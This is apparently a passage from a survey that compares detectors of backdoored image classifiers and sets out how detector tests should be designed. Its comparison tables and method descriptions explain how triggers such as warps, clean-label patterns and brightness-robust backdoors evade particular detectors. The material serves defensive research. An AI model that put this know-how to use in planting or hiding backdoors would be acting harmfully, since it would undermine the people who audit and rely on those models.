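In *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023), Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared STRIP with their own detector on 15 backdoors. Their detector needs only the labels the model outputs and a few clean images.

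Fu and colleagues' detector copies the centre of the suspicious image onto each of 30 clean images and counts how often the model then gives them the suspicious image's class. It also pastes the centre of each clean image over the suspicious one. If the trigger is in a corner, the model should still give the same class even though the original object is covered. The detector then adds random noise to the suspicious image and checks whether the class changes. It repeats these checks with 16 sizes of the central area and 16 noise levels, and flags images whose results are unusual compared with those of the clean images.

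The table shows nine of the 15 backdoors. The last column gives the detection and false-alarm rates of Fu and colleagues' detector, with its threshold set using another 100 clean images.

| Data set and trigger | AUROC, STRIP | AUROC, Fu and colleagues | Detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all-to-all attack | 0.457 | 0.938 | 100% / 7.6% |
| MNIST, "clean-label" attack | 0.914 | 0.934 | 100% / 8.3% |
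| MNIST, blended trigger | 0.910 | 0.974 | 91.4% / 2.5% |
| MNIST, one pixel in each corner | 0.937 | 0.953 | 100% / 5.3% |
| MNIST, one pixel in the centre | 0.782 | 0.989 | 92.6% / 1.1% |
| GTSRB, white square | 0.932 | 0.969 | 98.1% / 3.0% |
| ImageNet subset, invisible trigger | 0.875 | 0.984 | 97.6% / 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 0.510 | 0.924 | 87.1% / 11.2% |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 0.424 | 0.992 | 97.7% / 1.2% |

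STRIP did no better than chance on the all-to-all attack, where the model's prediction depends on both the digit and the trigger, so mixing in another digit can change the prediction. It also failed on both WaNet models, probably because mixing in a second image hides the slight displacements of a warp.

The single central pixel was harder for STRIP to detect than the four corner pixels. MNIST digits usually have strokes near the centre and almost never in the corners, so mixing in other digits is more likely to hide a central pixel. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that STRIP can destroy the trigger it is meant to reveal.

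The clean-label row is hard to interpret. In their general description, Fu and colleagues say they changed the labels of all poisoned images, which would not be a clean-label attack. The model's clean accuracy was also unusually low, at 89.1%, compared with at least 97% for their other MNIST models.

The detector needed the noise check to catch warps. Without it, the AUROC on the CIFAR-10 WaNet model fell from 0.924 to 0.508. A warp affects the whole image, so it can't be isolated in one part. Even with the noise check, the detector flagged one in nine clean images for that model.

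Xue and colleagues add a faint pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, that is meant to change the model's answer on most pictures but leave the trigger intact. They calculate the pattern from 300 clean images and flag any image whose answer stays the same after it is added. This takes two predictions per image, compared with up to 100 for STRIP, and they report detection rates of 99.6% to 99.9% on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. If the pattern fails to change the answer on 5% of clean images, the detector wrongly flags those 5%.

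### Brightening the image

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, are a different team from the one behind the 2021 overview of backdoor attacks. They developed the scaled-prediction consistency test that others later adapted for training data. They brighten each incoming image by factors of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and count how often the model's answer stays the same:

SPC = (factors that leave the answer unchanged) ÷ (number of factors)

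If the model gives four of the five brightened copies the same label as the original image, the score is 0.8. The defender flags images that score above a threshold. Brightening changes the model's predictions less often for some classes than for others, so a defender with about 100 clean images per class can adjust the score for the predicted class.

As in the training-data version, capping leaves black and white patches unchanged but alters most other colours. At a factor of 11, every channel value of 24 or more becomes 255, so mid-gray turns white. The only coloured patches that never change are those whose channel values are all 0 or 255, such as pure red or yellow. Whether a patch is gray-scale or RGB therefore doesn't determine whether it survives.

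A patch can also keep its colour but lose contrast with its background. Most of a bright photograph turns white when its pixel values are multiplied by a high factor, so a white square may disappear while a black one stands out more clearly. SCALE-UP might therefore work better on black squares than on white ones, but Guo and colleagues did not test patch colours separately. In an early experiment, they used a 4 × 4 square of random pixel values, and the model's confidence in the target class stayed fairly stable as they brightened the images, so a network can keep responding to a patch whose values have changed considerably.

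SCALE-UP sometimes fails on simple data sets such as MNIST and GTSRB. Guo and colleagues suspect that models fit the clean images so closely that their predictions for those images also stay the same under brightening. On MNIST, another reason may be that brightening hardly changes a clean digit, since the black background stays black and the white strokes stay white because pixel values are capped.

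Guo and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why the network's prediction for a triggered image stays the same. They replace the network with a simpler model that compares each image with the training images, and their result holds as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks poison far fewer images, so the argument explains why predictions tend to stay the same but guarantees little at a poisoning rate of 1%.

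Their experiments at low poisoning rates are more informative. At a rate of 0.4%, a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 had an ASR below 70%. SCALE-UP had an AUROC above 0.95 on the triggered images that fooled the model and above 0.8 on all triggered images. The lower figure includes images on which the trigger had no effect, and missing those does not harm the defender.

An attacker who controls the training process can train the model so that its prediction changes when a triggered image gets brighter. This reduced SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467, but it also made the backdoor so fragile that a little random noise on the image often stopped it working.

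*IBD-PSC* (2024) scales some of the model's weights instead of the pixels, which avoids the problem of capped colours. It requires access to the weights and checks whether the model's confidence holds, not just whether its label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, it produced fewer false alarms than SCALE-UP on clean images from both the target class and other classes.

### Looking for unnatural frequencies

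Frequency inspection, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses a second neural network to check the unaltered image for frequency patterns that natural photographs rarely contain. A pasted patch has sharp edges, which add strong high-frequency components. A warp only moves existing content, so it leaves less for the network to detect.

The colour shift of Jiang and colleagues should be even harder to find this way. It adds the same three values to every pixel, which changes the average colour but none of the waves, unless some pixels reach their minimum or maximum value.

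### The same attacks, different detectors

Guo and colleagues compared several of these tests on attacks that all had ASRs of about 98% or more, so weak backdoors can't explain the differences. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and adds a border, which moves a patch away from its usual place. TUAP is a clean-label attack whose trigger is a computed pattern that covers the whole image.

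| Detector | Patch, false labels (BadNets) | Patch, correct labels (Turner and colleagues) | Whole-image pattern, correct labels (TUAP) | Warp (WaNet) | Sample-specific (ISSBA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.989 | 0.941 | 0.671 | 0.475 | 0.498 |
| ShrinkPad | 0.951 | 0.957 | 0.869 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| Frequency inspection | 0.891 | 0.889 | 0.851 | 0.461 | 0.497 |
| SCALE-UP, no clean images | 0.971 | 0.947 | 0.816 | 0.918 | 0.945 |
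| SCALE-UP, with clean images | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.830 | 0.925 | 0.945 |

When the trigger was a patch, leaving the poisoned images correctly labeled made little difference to detection. Frequency inspection, which doesn't use the model's output, had almost the same AUROC for both patch attacks, while STRIP's AUROC was about 0.05 lower for the clean-label one. STRIP's AUROC fell by a further 0.27 when the clean-label trigger covered the whole image. A result for "clean-label attacks" could therefore be good or poor depending on whether a researcher tested the patch or the whole-image trigger.

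The detectors differ most on the warp and the sample-specific trigger. SCALE-UP detected both, while the other three were close to chance. Its advantage depends partly on the model's architecture. On TinyImageNet, without access to clean images, SCALE-UP's AUROC for ISSBA, the sample-specific trigger, was 0.948 with a ResNet but 0.767 with VGG-19.

STRIP and SCALE-UP also differ on source-specific backdoors, whose triggers work only on images from one class. On CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC for a source-specific patch was 0.617, while SCALE-UP's was 0.971, the same as for an ordinary patch. SCALE-UP brightens the image without adding objects from other classes, so the trigger stays with the class it was made for.

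These AUROC values summarise performance across all thresholds and don't give the false-alarm rate at any one of them. Guo and colleagues also used poisoning rates of 5% to 10%, so the results mostly apply to backdoors the model had learned thoroughly.

### Corruptions and correlated features

Guo and colleagues also tried adding random noise instead of brightening the image, and again flagged images whose predictions stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, in the setting without clean images, the AUROC was 0.939 for BadNets but 0.497 for WaNet and 0.421 for ISSBA. A value below 0.5 means predictions tended to change more readily for triggered images than for clean ones.

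This helps explain why noise was so useful to Fu and colleagues. Their detector can flag an image when the classifier's answer is either unusually fragile or unusually stable under noise. A patch may survive noise that ruins a warp, so a rule that flags only stable answers will miss the warp.

TeCo, a 2023 detector, uses this variation. It applies many kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, and increases each until the model's predicted label changes. For a clean image, the label should change at about the same level under each corruption, while for a triggered image it may change early under some and late under others. Suppose the label changes at levels 3, 3 and 4 for one image and at levels 1, 5 and 5 for another. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 1.9, so the second image is more suspicious. TeCo needs only the model's predicted labels and no clean images.

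Beatrix examines the network's features instead of its answers. It calculates a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of features is active in the same places. For two features with activities a and b at each position in the image, the entry is:

G(a, b) = Σ a · b

If two features have activities (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1) at three positions, their entry in the matrix is (1 × 0) + (0 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 2. Beatrix compares the whole matrix with those of clean images from the predicted class, so it needs some clean images and access to the network's internal activity. A stamped image of a frog that the model labels "truck" may activate an unusual combination of features even if no single feature is unusual. The same could be true of a sample-specific trigger, whose pixels vary from image to image but may still produce similar combinations.

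*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) lists both among existing detectors for incoming images but includes neither in its comparison.

### Removing suspicious regions

A defender can also try to remove the trigger and then use the model's prediction for the repaired image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do this with TRIM, which needs access only to the model's predictions and requires no clean images.

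TRIM first divides the image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model. It leaves out regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because these probably show the main object or the background. It then repaints each remaining region to match its surroundings and runs the classifier on the result. If the prediction changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it repaints all suspicious regions in the original image and uses the classifier's new prediction.

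A clean image can also fail this test, because removing a small but informative part, such as a bird's beak, may change the classifier's prediction. The table shows the ASR before and after the repair, and the false-alarm rate where Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report one. All rows except the last are for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, ShrinkPad | ASR, TRIM | False alarms, TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
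| Patch (BadNets) | 97.2% | 7.4% | 3.3% | – |
| Blended | 100% | 7.1% | 6.1% | – |
| Clean-label (Turner and colleagues) | 99.0% | 9.1% | 1.2% | – |
| Two separate triggers | 91.6% | 38.5% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Trigger in several scattered parts | 88.2% | 19.6% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Input-Aware (sample-specific) | 98.1% | 47.3% | 16.3% | 5.1% |
| VSSC (semantic), ImageNet-10 | 91.6% | 58.9% | 5.1% | 6.2% |

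The clean-label backdoor was the easiest to disable in this table. Its trigger was a small patch, and TRIM never uses the training labels. The sample-specific trigger was the hardest. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy attribute this partly to TRIM's memory of earlier triggers, which stores the features of regions it has already checked. This memory lets TRIM recognise a repeated patch quickly but helps less when the pattern keeps changing.

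The result for the blended trigger probably doesn't extend to an overlay on the whole image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report a 3 × 3 pixel trigger for that test, which suggests a small, semi-transparent patch. A full overlay would be hard to repair, because TRIM can't repaint most of the picture without losing the object. Warps, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test, pose the same difficulty.

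The ASR before the repair also matters. In one of their tests, on the ten classes of ImageNet-10, an attack with a changing trigger had an ASR of only 10.5% with no defence. This is about what a clean model would score, so the 5.9% left after the repair is little evidence of how well TRIM works.

Repairing images makes the classifier less accurate on clean ones. Averaged over five attacks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8% with TRIM and to 73.3% with ShrinkPad. Repair can also be slow. Repainting one region with an image generator takes about six seconds, though a simpler method suitable for small images takes 0.02 seconds. On traffic signs, Gao and colleagues needed only ten mixed images per input, and STRIP took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

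### Faint in training, stronger in use

An attacker can make the trigger stronger when the model is in use than it was in training, as Barni and colleagues did with their brightness ramp. Saha and colleagues' hidden patch is the extreme case, because it isn't visible in the training images at all.

Narcissus follows the same pattern. Tajalli and colleagues measured the largest change it made to any colour value in CIFAR-10 images, on a scale from 0 to 1.

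| Narcissus on CIFAR-10 | Training images | Images submitted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 0.063 | 0.188 |
| The same change in colour levels out of 255 | 16 | 48 |
| Structural similarity to the original (1 = identical) | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The clean-label trigger is three times as strong in use as in training. Someone inspecting the training data has to find a faint pattern on correctly labelled images, while a detector that checks incoming images can look for a much more visible pattern on images that the model then misclassifies. The detector may therefore catch a clean-label attack that a search of the training data missed.

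Input tests can still fail when a trigger is more visible. TUAP, like Narcissus, uses a calculated whole-image pattern with correct labels, and STRIP had an AUROC of only 0.671 against TUAP, compared with 0.851 for frequency inspection. The attacker can also submit a fainter trigger, but the attack then succeeds less often, as with Barni and colleagues' ramp.

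## How should a detector be tested across trigger types?

A detector can only find traces that an attack leaves. Tajalli and colleagues measured those traces for ten attacks on four data sets and three architectures. They examined the pixels of the triggered images, the network's internal features and its weights. They call the traces "footprints" rather than "stealthiness" because no finite set of measurements covers every way of looking for a backdoor.

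### One measurement from each place

Even when only pixel changes are measured, the choice of measure can decide which attack looks less conspicuous. On CIFAR-100, the largest change to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.84 for a BadNets patch and 0.02 for BppAttack, which slightly rounds every colour in the image. But all the changes in an image add up to 13.3 for the patch and 24.3 for BppAttack, because the patch leaves most of the image unchanged.

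For features, Tajalli and colleagues use the silhouette score, which compares the poisoned training images with the clean ones. Each image gets the score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the image's average distance to the others in its own group, and b is its average distance to the images in the other group. If a is 2 and b is 4, the score is 0.5. An average score near 1 means the groups are far apart, and one near 0 means they overlap.

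For weights, one measure is the trigger-activated change (TAC). A convolutional layer is made up of channels, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern. TAC compares a channel's activity on an image x with its activity on the triggered version x′:

TAC = average of ‖a(x′) − a(x)‖

Here a(x) is the channel's activity across the image, and the bars denote the length of the difference. The reported value is the largest among the channels in the last convolutional layer. A high value means at least one channel reacts strongly to the trigger.

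The study's measures are research tools rather than detectors. All but one require the trigger or the list of poisoned images, which a defender doesn't have.

### What a family label hides

Tajalli and colleagues sort the ten attacks into five families and summarise how large a footprint each family leaves.

| Family | Attacks | Pixels | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and blend | BadNets, Blend | Low to mixed | High | High |
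| Imperceptible | WaNet, BppAttack | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Adaptive (designed to blend in with clean features) | Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Clean-label | Narcissus, Grond | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Supply-chain | DFST, DFBA | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

The table suggests that clean-label attacks are easy to see in the pixels but hard to find in the weights. Each family contains only two attacks, though, and the two can differ a lot. The next table gives the average rank of four of the attacks, from 0 (smallest footprint) to 1 (largest).

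| Attack | Pixels | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The clean-label family is rated "high" for pixels because of Narcissus, since Grond ranks between BadNets and Blend. In the weights, Narcissus is closer to Blend than to Grond. Grond is designed to leave little trace in the weights, and its method requires control over the training procedure, so its low rank there is weak evidence about the effect of correct labels. The two clean-label attacks differ clearly from the patch and the overlay only in the features.

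The poisoning rate can also reverse a comparison. These are the TAC values for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | 5% poisoned | 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.90 | 8.03 |
| Narcissus | 6.23 | 2.15 |
| Grond | 2.43 | 2.30 |

At 5%, Narcissus leaves a larger trace than BadNets, but at 0.3% the BadNets trace is almost four times as large as that of Narcissus. Small gaps in this table mean little, because TAC typically varied by about 17% when Tajalli and colleagues retrained BadNets and three other attacks on this network with new random seeds.

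The features show a similar pattern. When the poisoning rate fell from 5% to 0.3%, the silhouette score of Narcissus dropped from 0.491 to about zero, while that of BadNets dropped only from 0.507 to 0.355. The Narcissus backdoor still worked at the lower rate, but the attacker had altered only 3% of the target class instead of half.

The silhouette score uses the training images, in which the Narcissus pattern is faint. A second feature measure, which uses triggered test images, fell only from 2.23 to 1.90. This is further evidence that Narcissus can be easier to find in incoming images than in the training data.

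A small footprint can also be a sign that an attack failed. On ViT-Small, a vision transformer, WaNet's ASR was only 22%, and its second feature measure was 0.29, compared with 1.83 on the ResNet18. BppAttack's ASR on ViT-Small was only 3.5%, and its value on the same measure was 0.02, compared with 1.91 on the ResNet18. By this measure, BppAttack was the best-hidden attack on ViT-Small, but it had barely implanted a backdoor.

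### Do quieter attacks escape detection?

Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Three reconstruct triggers, four look for poisoned or triggered images, and three repair the model. The researchers adjusted the results for the data set and the ASR, then checked whether attacks with smaller footprints did better against each defence.

Footprints in the pixels correlated most closely with the results of defences that work on the input, footprints in the features with those of image detectors, and footprints in the weights with those of pruning and repair. No single measure predicted the results of all ten defences. These correlations come from ten attacks that differ in many ways, so they don't prove that a small footprint caused an attack to evade a defence. But they suggest that a good test needs attacks with small footprints in different places, because ten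 attacks with faint triggers would mostly test one kind of difficulty.

### What published tests use

Most published tests are much narrower. In their 2025 review, Abad and colleagues found that the 183 papers typically test a defence on one to five attacks, three data sets and one to three types of network. BadNets and Blend are the most common attacks, and the networks are usually ResNets. The newest of the five most common attacks is SIG, a sine-wave attack that Barni and colleagues published in 2019, although the review dates it to 2021. SIG is a clean-label attack, but Abad and colleagues found that papers largely overlook attacks of this type.

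Other gaps make the results hard to compare:

- Only about 58% of the papers test an attacker who knows about the defence.
- Most don't discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor.
- Only nine of the 183 report how stealthy their attacks are.
- About 5% report how long the defence takes to run.

The second gap can hide serious damage to clean accuracy. When Abad and colleagues applied defences to CIFAR-100 models that had no backdoor, average clean accuracy was 3.6% after AIBD and about 70% or more after several other defences.

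They also tested Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, three model detectors that search for triggers. The detectors found working BadNets backdoors on several architectures but missed working Narcissus backdoors. Narcissus uses both correct labels and a trigger that covers the whole image, so we can't tell from this result which of the two caused the misses. The description of the experiment mentions ten poisoned models but no clean ones, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

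Testing on a hard attack also can't replace testing on an easy one. One defence in the review, compatibility clustering, left BadNets with an attack success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. Researchers might skip such a simple attack because they assume any recent defence can stop it.

### What BackdoorBench adds

BackdoorBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, addresses this narrowness by running many attacks and defences under the same conditions. It covers 11,492 combinations of attack and defence, with five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Its results by attack show how well defences disable backdoors, but none of its five measures is a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

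One of them, the defence effectiveness rate (DER), combines the fall in ASR with the loss of clean accuracy:

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If either value rises, its fall counts as zero. If a defence cuts the ASR from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 94% to 90%, the DER is (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) / 2 = 0.93. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, most defences had a high DER against BadNets, but most had a low DER against Blend on all four data sets. Both attacks date from 2017 and use false labels, so neither age nor labelling explains the gap. Testing only on BadNets would make most of these defences look better than they are.

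The effect of the poisoning rate depended on the defence. With activation clustering and spectral signatures, the remaining ASR mostly rose with the poisoning rate, probably because the defences missed more poisoned images. With defences that retrain the model on clean images, including the repair step of Neural Cleanse, the ASR first rose and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits clean images less well, so retraining changes its weights more. A detector test should therefore include at least three poisoning rates, since two could miss a peak between them.

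### Polygons and photo filters in TrojAI

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on backdoor detection called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme's organisers built test models and evaluated detectors on models that the detectors' developers couldn't see.

In the early rounds, the organisers pasted traffic signs onto street photographs and used coloured polygons as triggers. A model could contain up to four triggers. Some worked only on one class, some only in a particular place and some only in a particular colour, so a red polygon might activate the backdoor while the same polygon in blue had no effect. The organisers often also included training images with triggers that were not supposed to work, so that the model couldn't just respond to every patch.

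Such a colour-dependent trigger tests whether a detector can find the trigger's colour, which an ordinary RGB patch may not. A model trained only on red patches might also respond to gray ones of the same shape, in which case a detector doesn't need to find the colour. Researchers who compare gray-scale and RGB triggers can check for this by measuring the ASR of each patch in other colours.

The programme also used "Instagram" triggers, which change the colours of the whole image, for instance by adding a sepia tone. Reese and colleagues note that these triggers violate the assumption, built into many detectors, that a trigger is a compact patch.

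They judge trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. Analysing the weights was faster and worked best on small models when the defender had reference models for comparison. The programme also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that models learn from ordinary data. These make false alarms harder to define, because a detector may flag a clean model that has an exploitable shortcut.

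### Changing one setting at a time

A new test can start from one ordinary attack and change one setting in each group of models. The table gives an example for a model detector on CIFAR-10.

| Setting | Starting point | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Gray patch with random values | RGB patch with random values |
| Labels | False | Correct, with adversarial changes to the pictures; false, with the same changes |
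| Size | 5 × 5 pixels | 3 × 3; 8 × 8 |
| Position | Bottom right corner | Top left corner; middle |
| Poisoning rate | 1% | 0.3%; 5% |
| Architecture | ResNet18 | VGG16; ViT-Small |

This makes 12 groups, including the starting point. With 20 models in each group and 20 clean models for each architecture, the test needs 300 models. Testing every combination would take 9,720 backdoored models.

Varying one setting at a time takes fewer tests but misses effects that appear only when two settings change together. In the 2023 study of patch colour by Abad and colleagues, small black or white squares in the middle of CIFAR-10 images failed on most networks, whereas green ones could work. Testing colours only in a corner would miss this difference. A few combinations are therefore worth adding, starting with an RGB patch in the middle and an RGB patch with correct labels.

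Whole-image triggers need their own groups, because they have no position to vary. BackdoorBench already contains four attacks that separate coverage from labelling:

| | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | BadNets | LC (Turner and colleagues' attack) |
| Faint whole-image pattern | Blend | SIG |

If a detector misses both attacks in the bottom row, the trigger's coverage is the likely problem. If it misses both in the right-hand column, the labels or the changes that come with them are more likely. Averaging LC and SIG into one "clean-label" score would lose this information. Adding a warp, a sample-specific trigger and a colour filter to the tests would cover most of the remaining trigger types.

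### Making sure that the backdoors work

A backdoored model should count in the results only if its attack success rate is high, such as 90% or more. There are two ways to reach that rate, and they are useful for answering different questions.

One approach is to use the same poisoning rate for every attack and discard the models in which the backdoor failed. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for models that locate objects in images, with random trigger patterns, sizes, positions and rates. It keeps 18 successful models for each type of attack. The number of discarded models also matters, because the remaining ones may be unusual. When Tajalli and colleagues required an attack success rate of at least 80%, all eight BadNets configurations remained, but only one of the eight Grond configurations did.

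The second way is to adjust the poisoning rate until the attacks are equally strong. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) uses the lowest rate that gives each attack an ASR of about 90%. This is fairer to a detector that relies on the strength of the backdoor, but the number of poisoned images then differs between attacks, which could decide the result for a detector that searches the training data. An experimenter can run both versions if the budget allows.

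Each attack should also be repeated with different seeds, because the seed can change the strength of the backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues trained four attacks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds each. The ASR varied by less than half a percentage point for three of them, but WaNet's ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% with the same settings. The two WaNet runs with weaker backdoors also left smaller traces. Each repeat should also use a new random choice of images to poison, since Wu and colleagues found that this choice affects the ASR at a poisoning rate of 1%.

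Detectors that examine images need to be tested on just as many models. A researcher can easily test 9,000 triggered images on one backdoored network and get a very precise detection rate for that network, but that rate is a poor guide to how well the detector will work on another network with the same type of trigger.

### Which clean models to include

Clean models should vary as much as the backdoored ones. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which concerns language models, the detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The original false-alarm rate came only from clean models trained in one way. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still found every backdoored model in that test.

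*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection* guards against this problem by varying the learning rate, batch size and seed of its clean models. It trains 18 of them for each combination of data set and architecture. A detector that flags none of the 18 could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 18%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. With 60 clean models and no false alarms, the upper end would be about 6%.

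Large collections often contain far fewer clean models than backdoored ones. The main benchmark of Yu and colleagues has 4,850 backdoored models and 426 clean ones. When they compared their detector with others on the colour data sets, they used between 11 and 13 clean models per architecture, so one false alarm changed an architecture's false-alarm rate by eight or nine percentage points.

### How an average can hide a failure

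Suppose a detector examines 100 backdoored models, 20 for each of five trigger types, and 20 clean ones. The numbers here are invented.

| Models | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray-scale patch | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| RGB patch | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Patch with correct labels | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Overlay | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Warp | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| All backdoored models | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Clean models | 1 of 20 | 5% |

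The detector flags warped-trigger models hardly more often than clean ones, and with so few models, the difference between two flagged and one could easily be chance. A developer worried about warped triggers would gain almost nothing from using this detector, even though a paper could truthfully report an overall detection rate of 80% with 5% false alarms.

The average also depends on the mix of models. If 4% of the backdoored models had warp triggers, the same detector's average detection rate would be 94%. If half did, it would be 54%. Two papers can therefore correctly report very different averages for the same detector.

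Reporting results separately for each trigger type avoids this problem, provided that every type uses the same threshold. A separate threshold for each type would make the detector look better than it is, because a defender doesn't know which trigger to expect. Counts should appear next to the percentages, because a small sample leaves the true detection rate uncertain. For the warp, two detections in 20 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

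### The limits of universal detection

No test can show that a detector works on every possible trigger. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that detection is impossible without any assumption about the attacker, except when the data can take only very few values. Every useful detector must therefore assume something about the attack, openly or not, as Khaddaj and colleagues also argue for poisoned training images. Pichler and colleagues point out that some detectors still work well on particular kinds of attack. An experimenter can look for hidden assumptions by setting the detector's thresholds without one trigger type, testing the detector on that type, and repeating this for each of the others.
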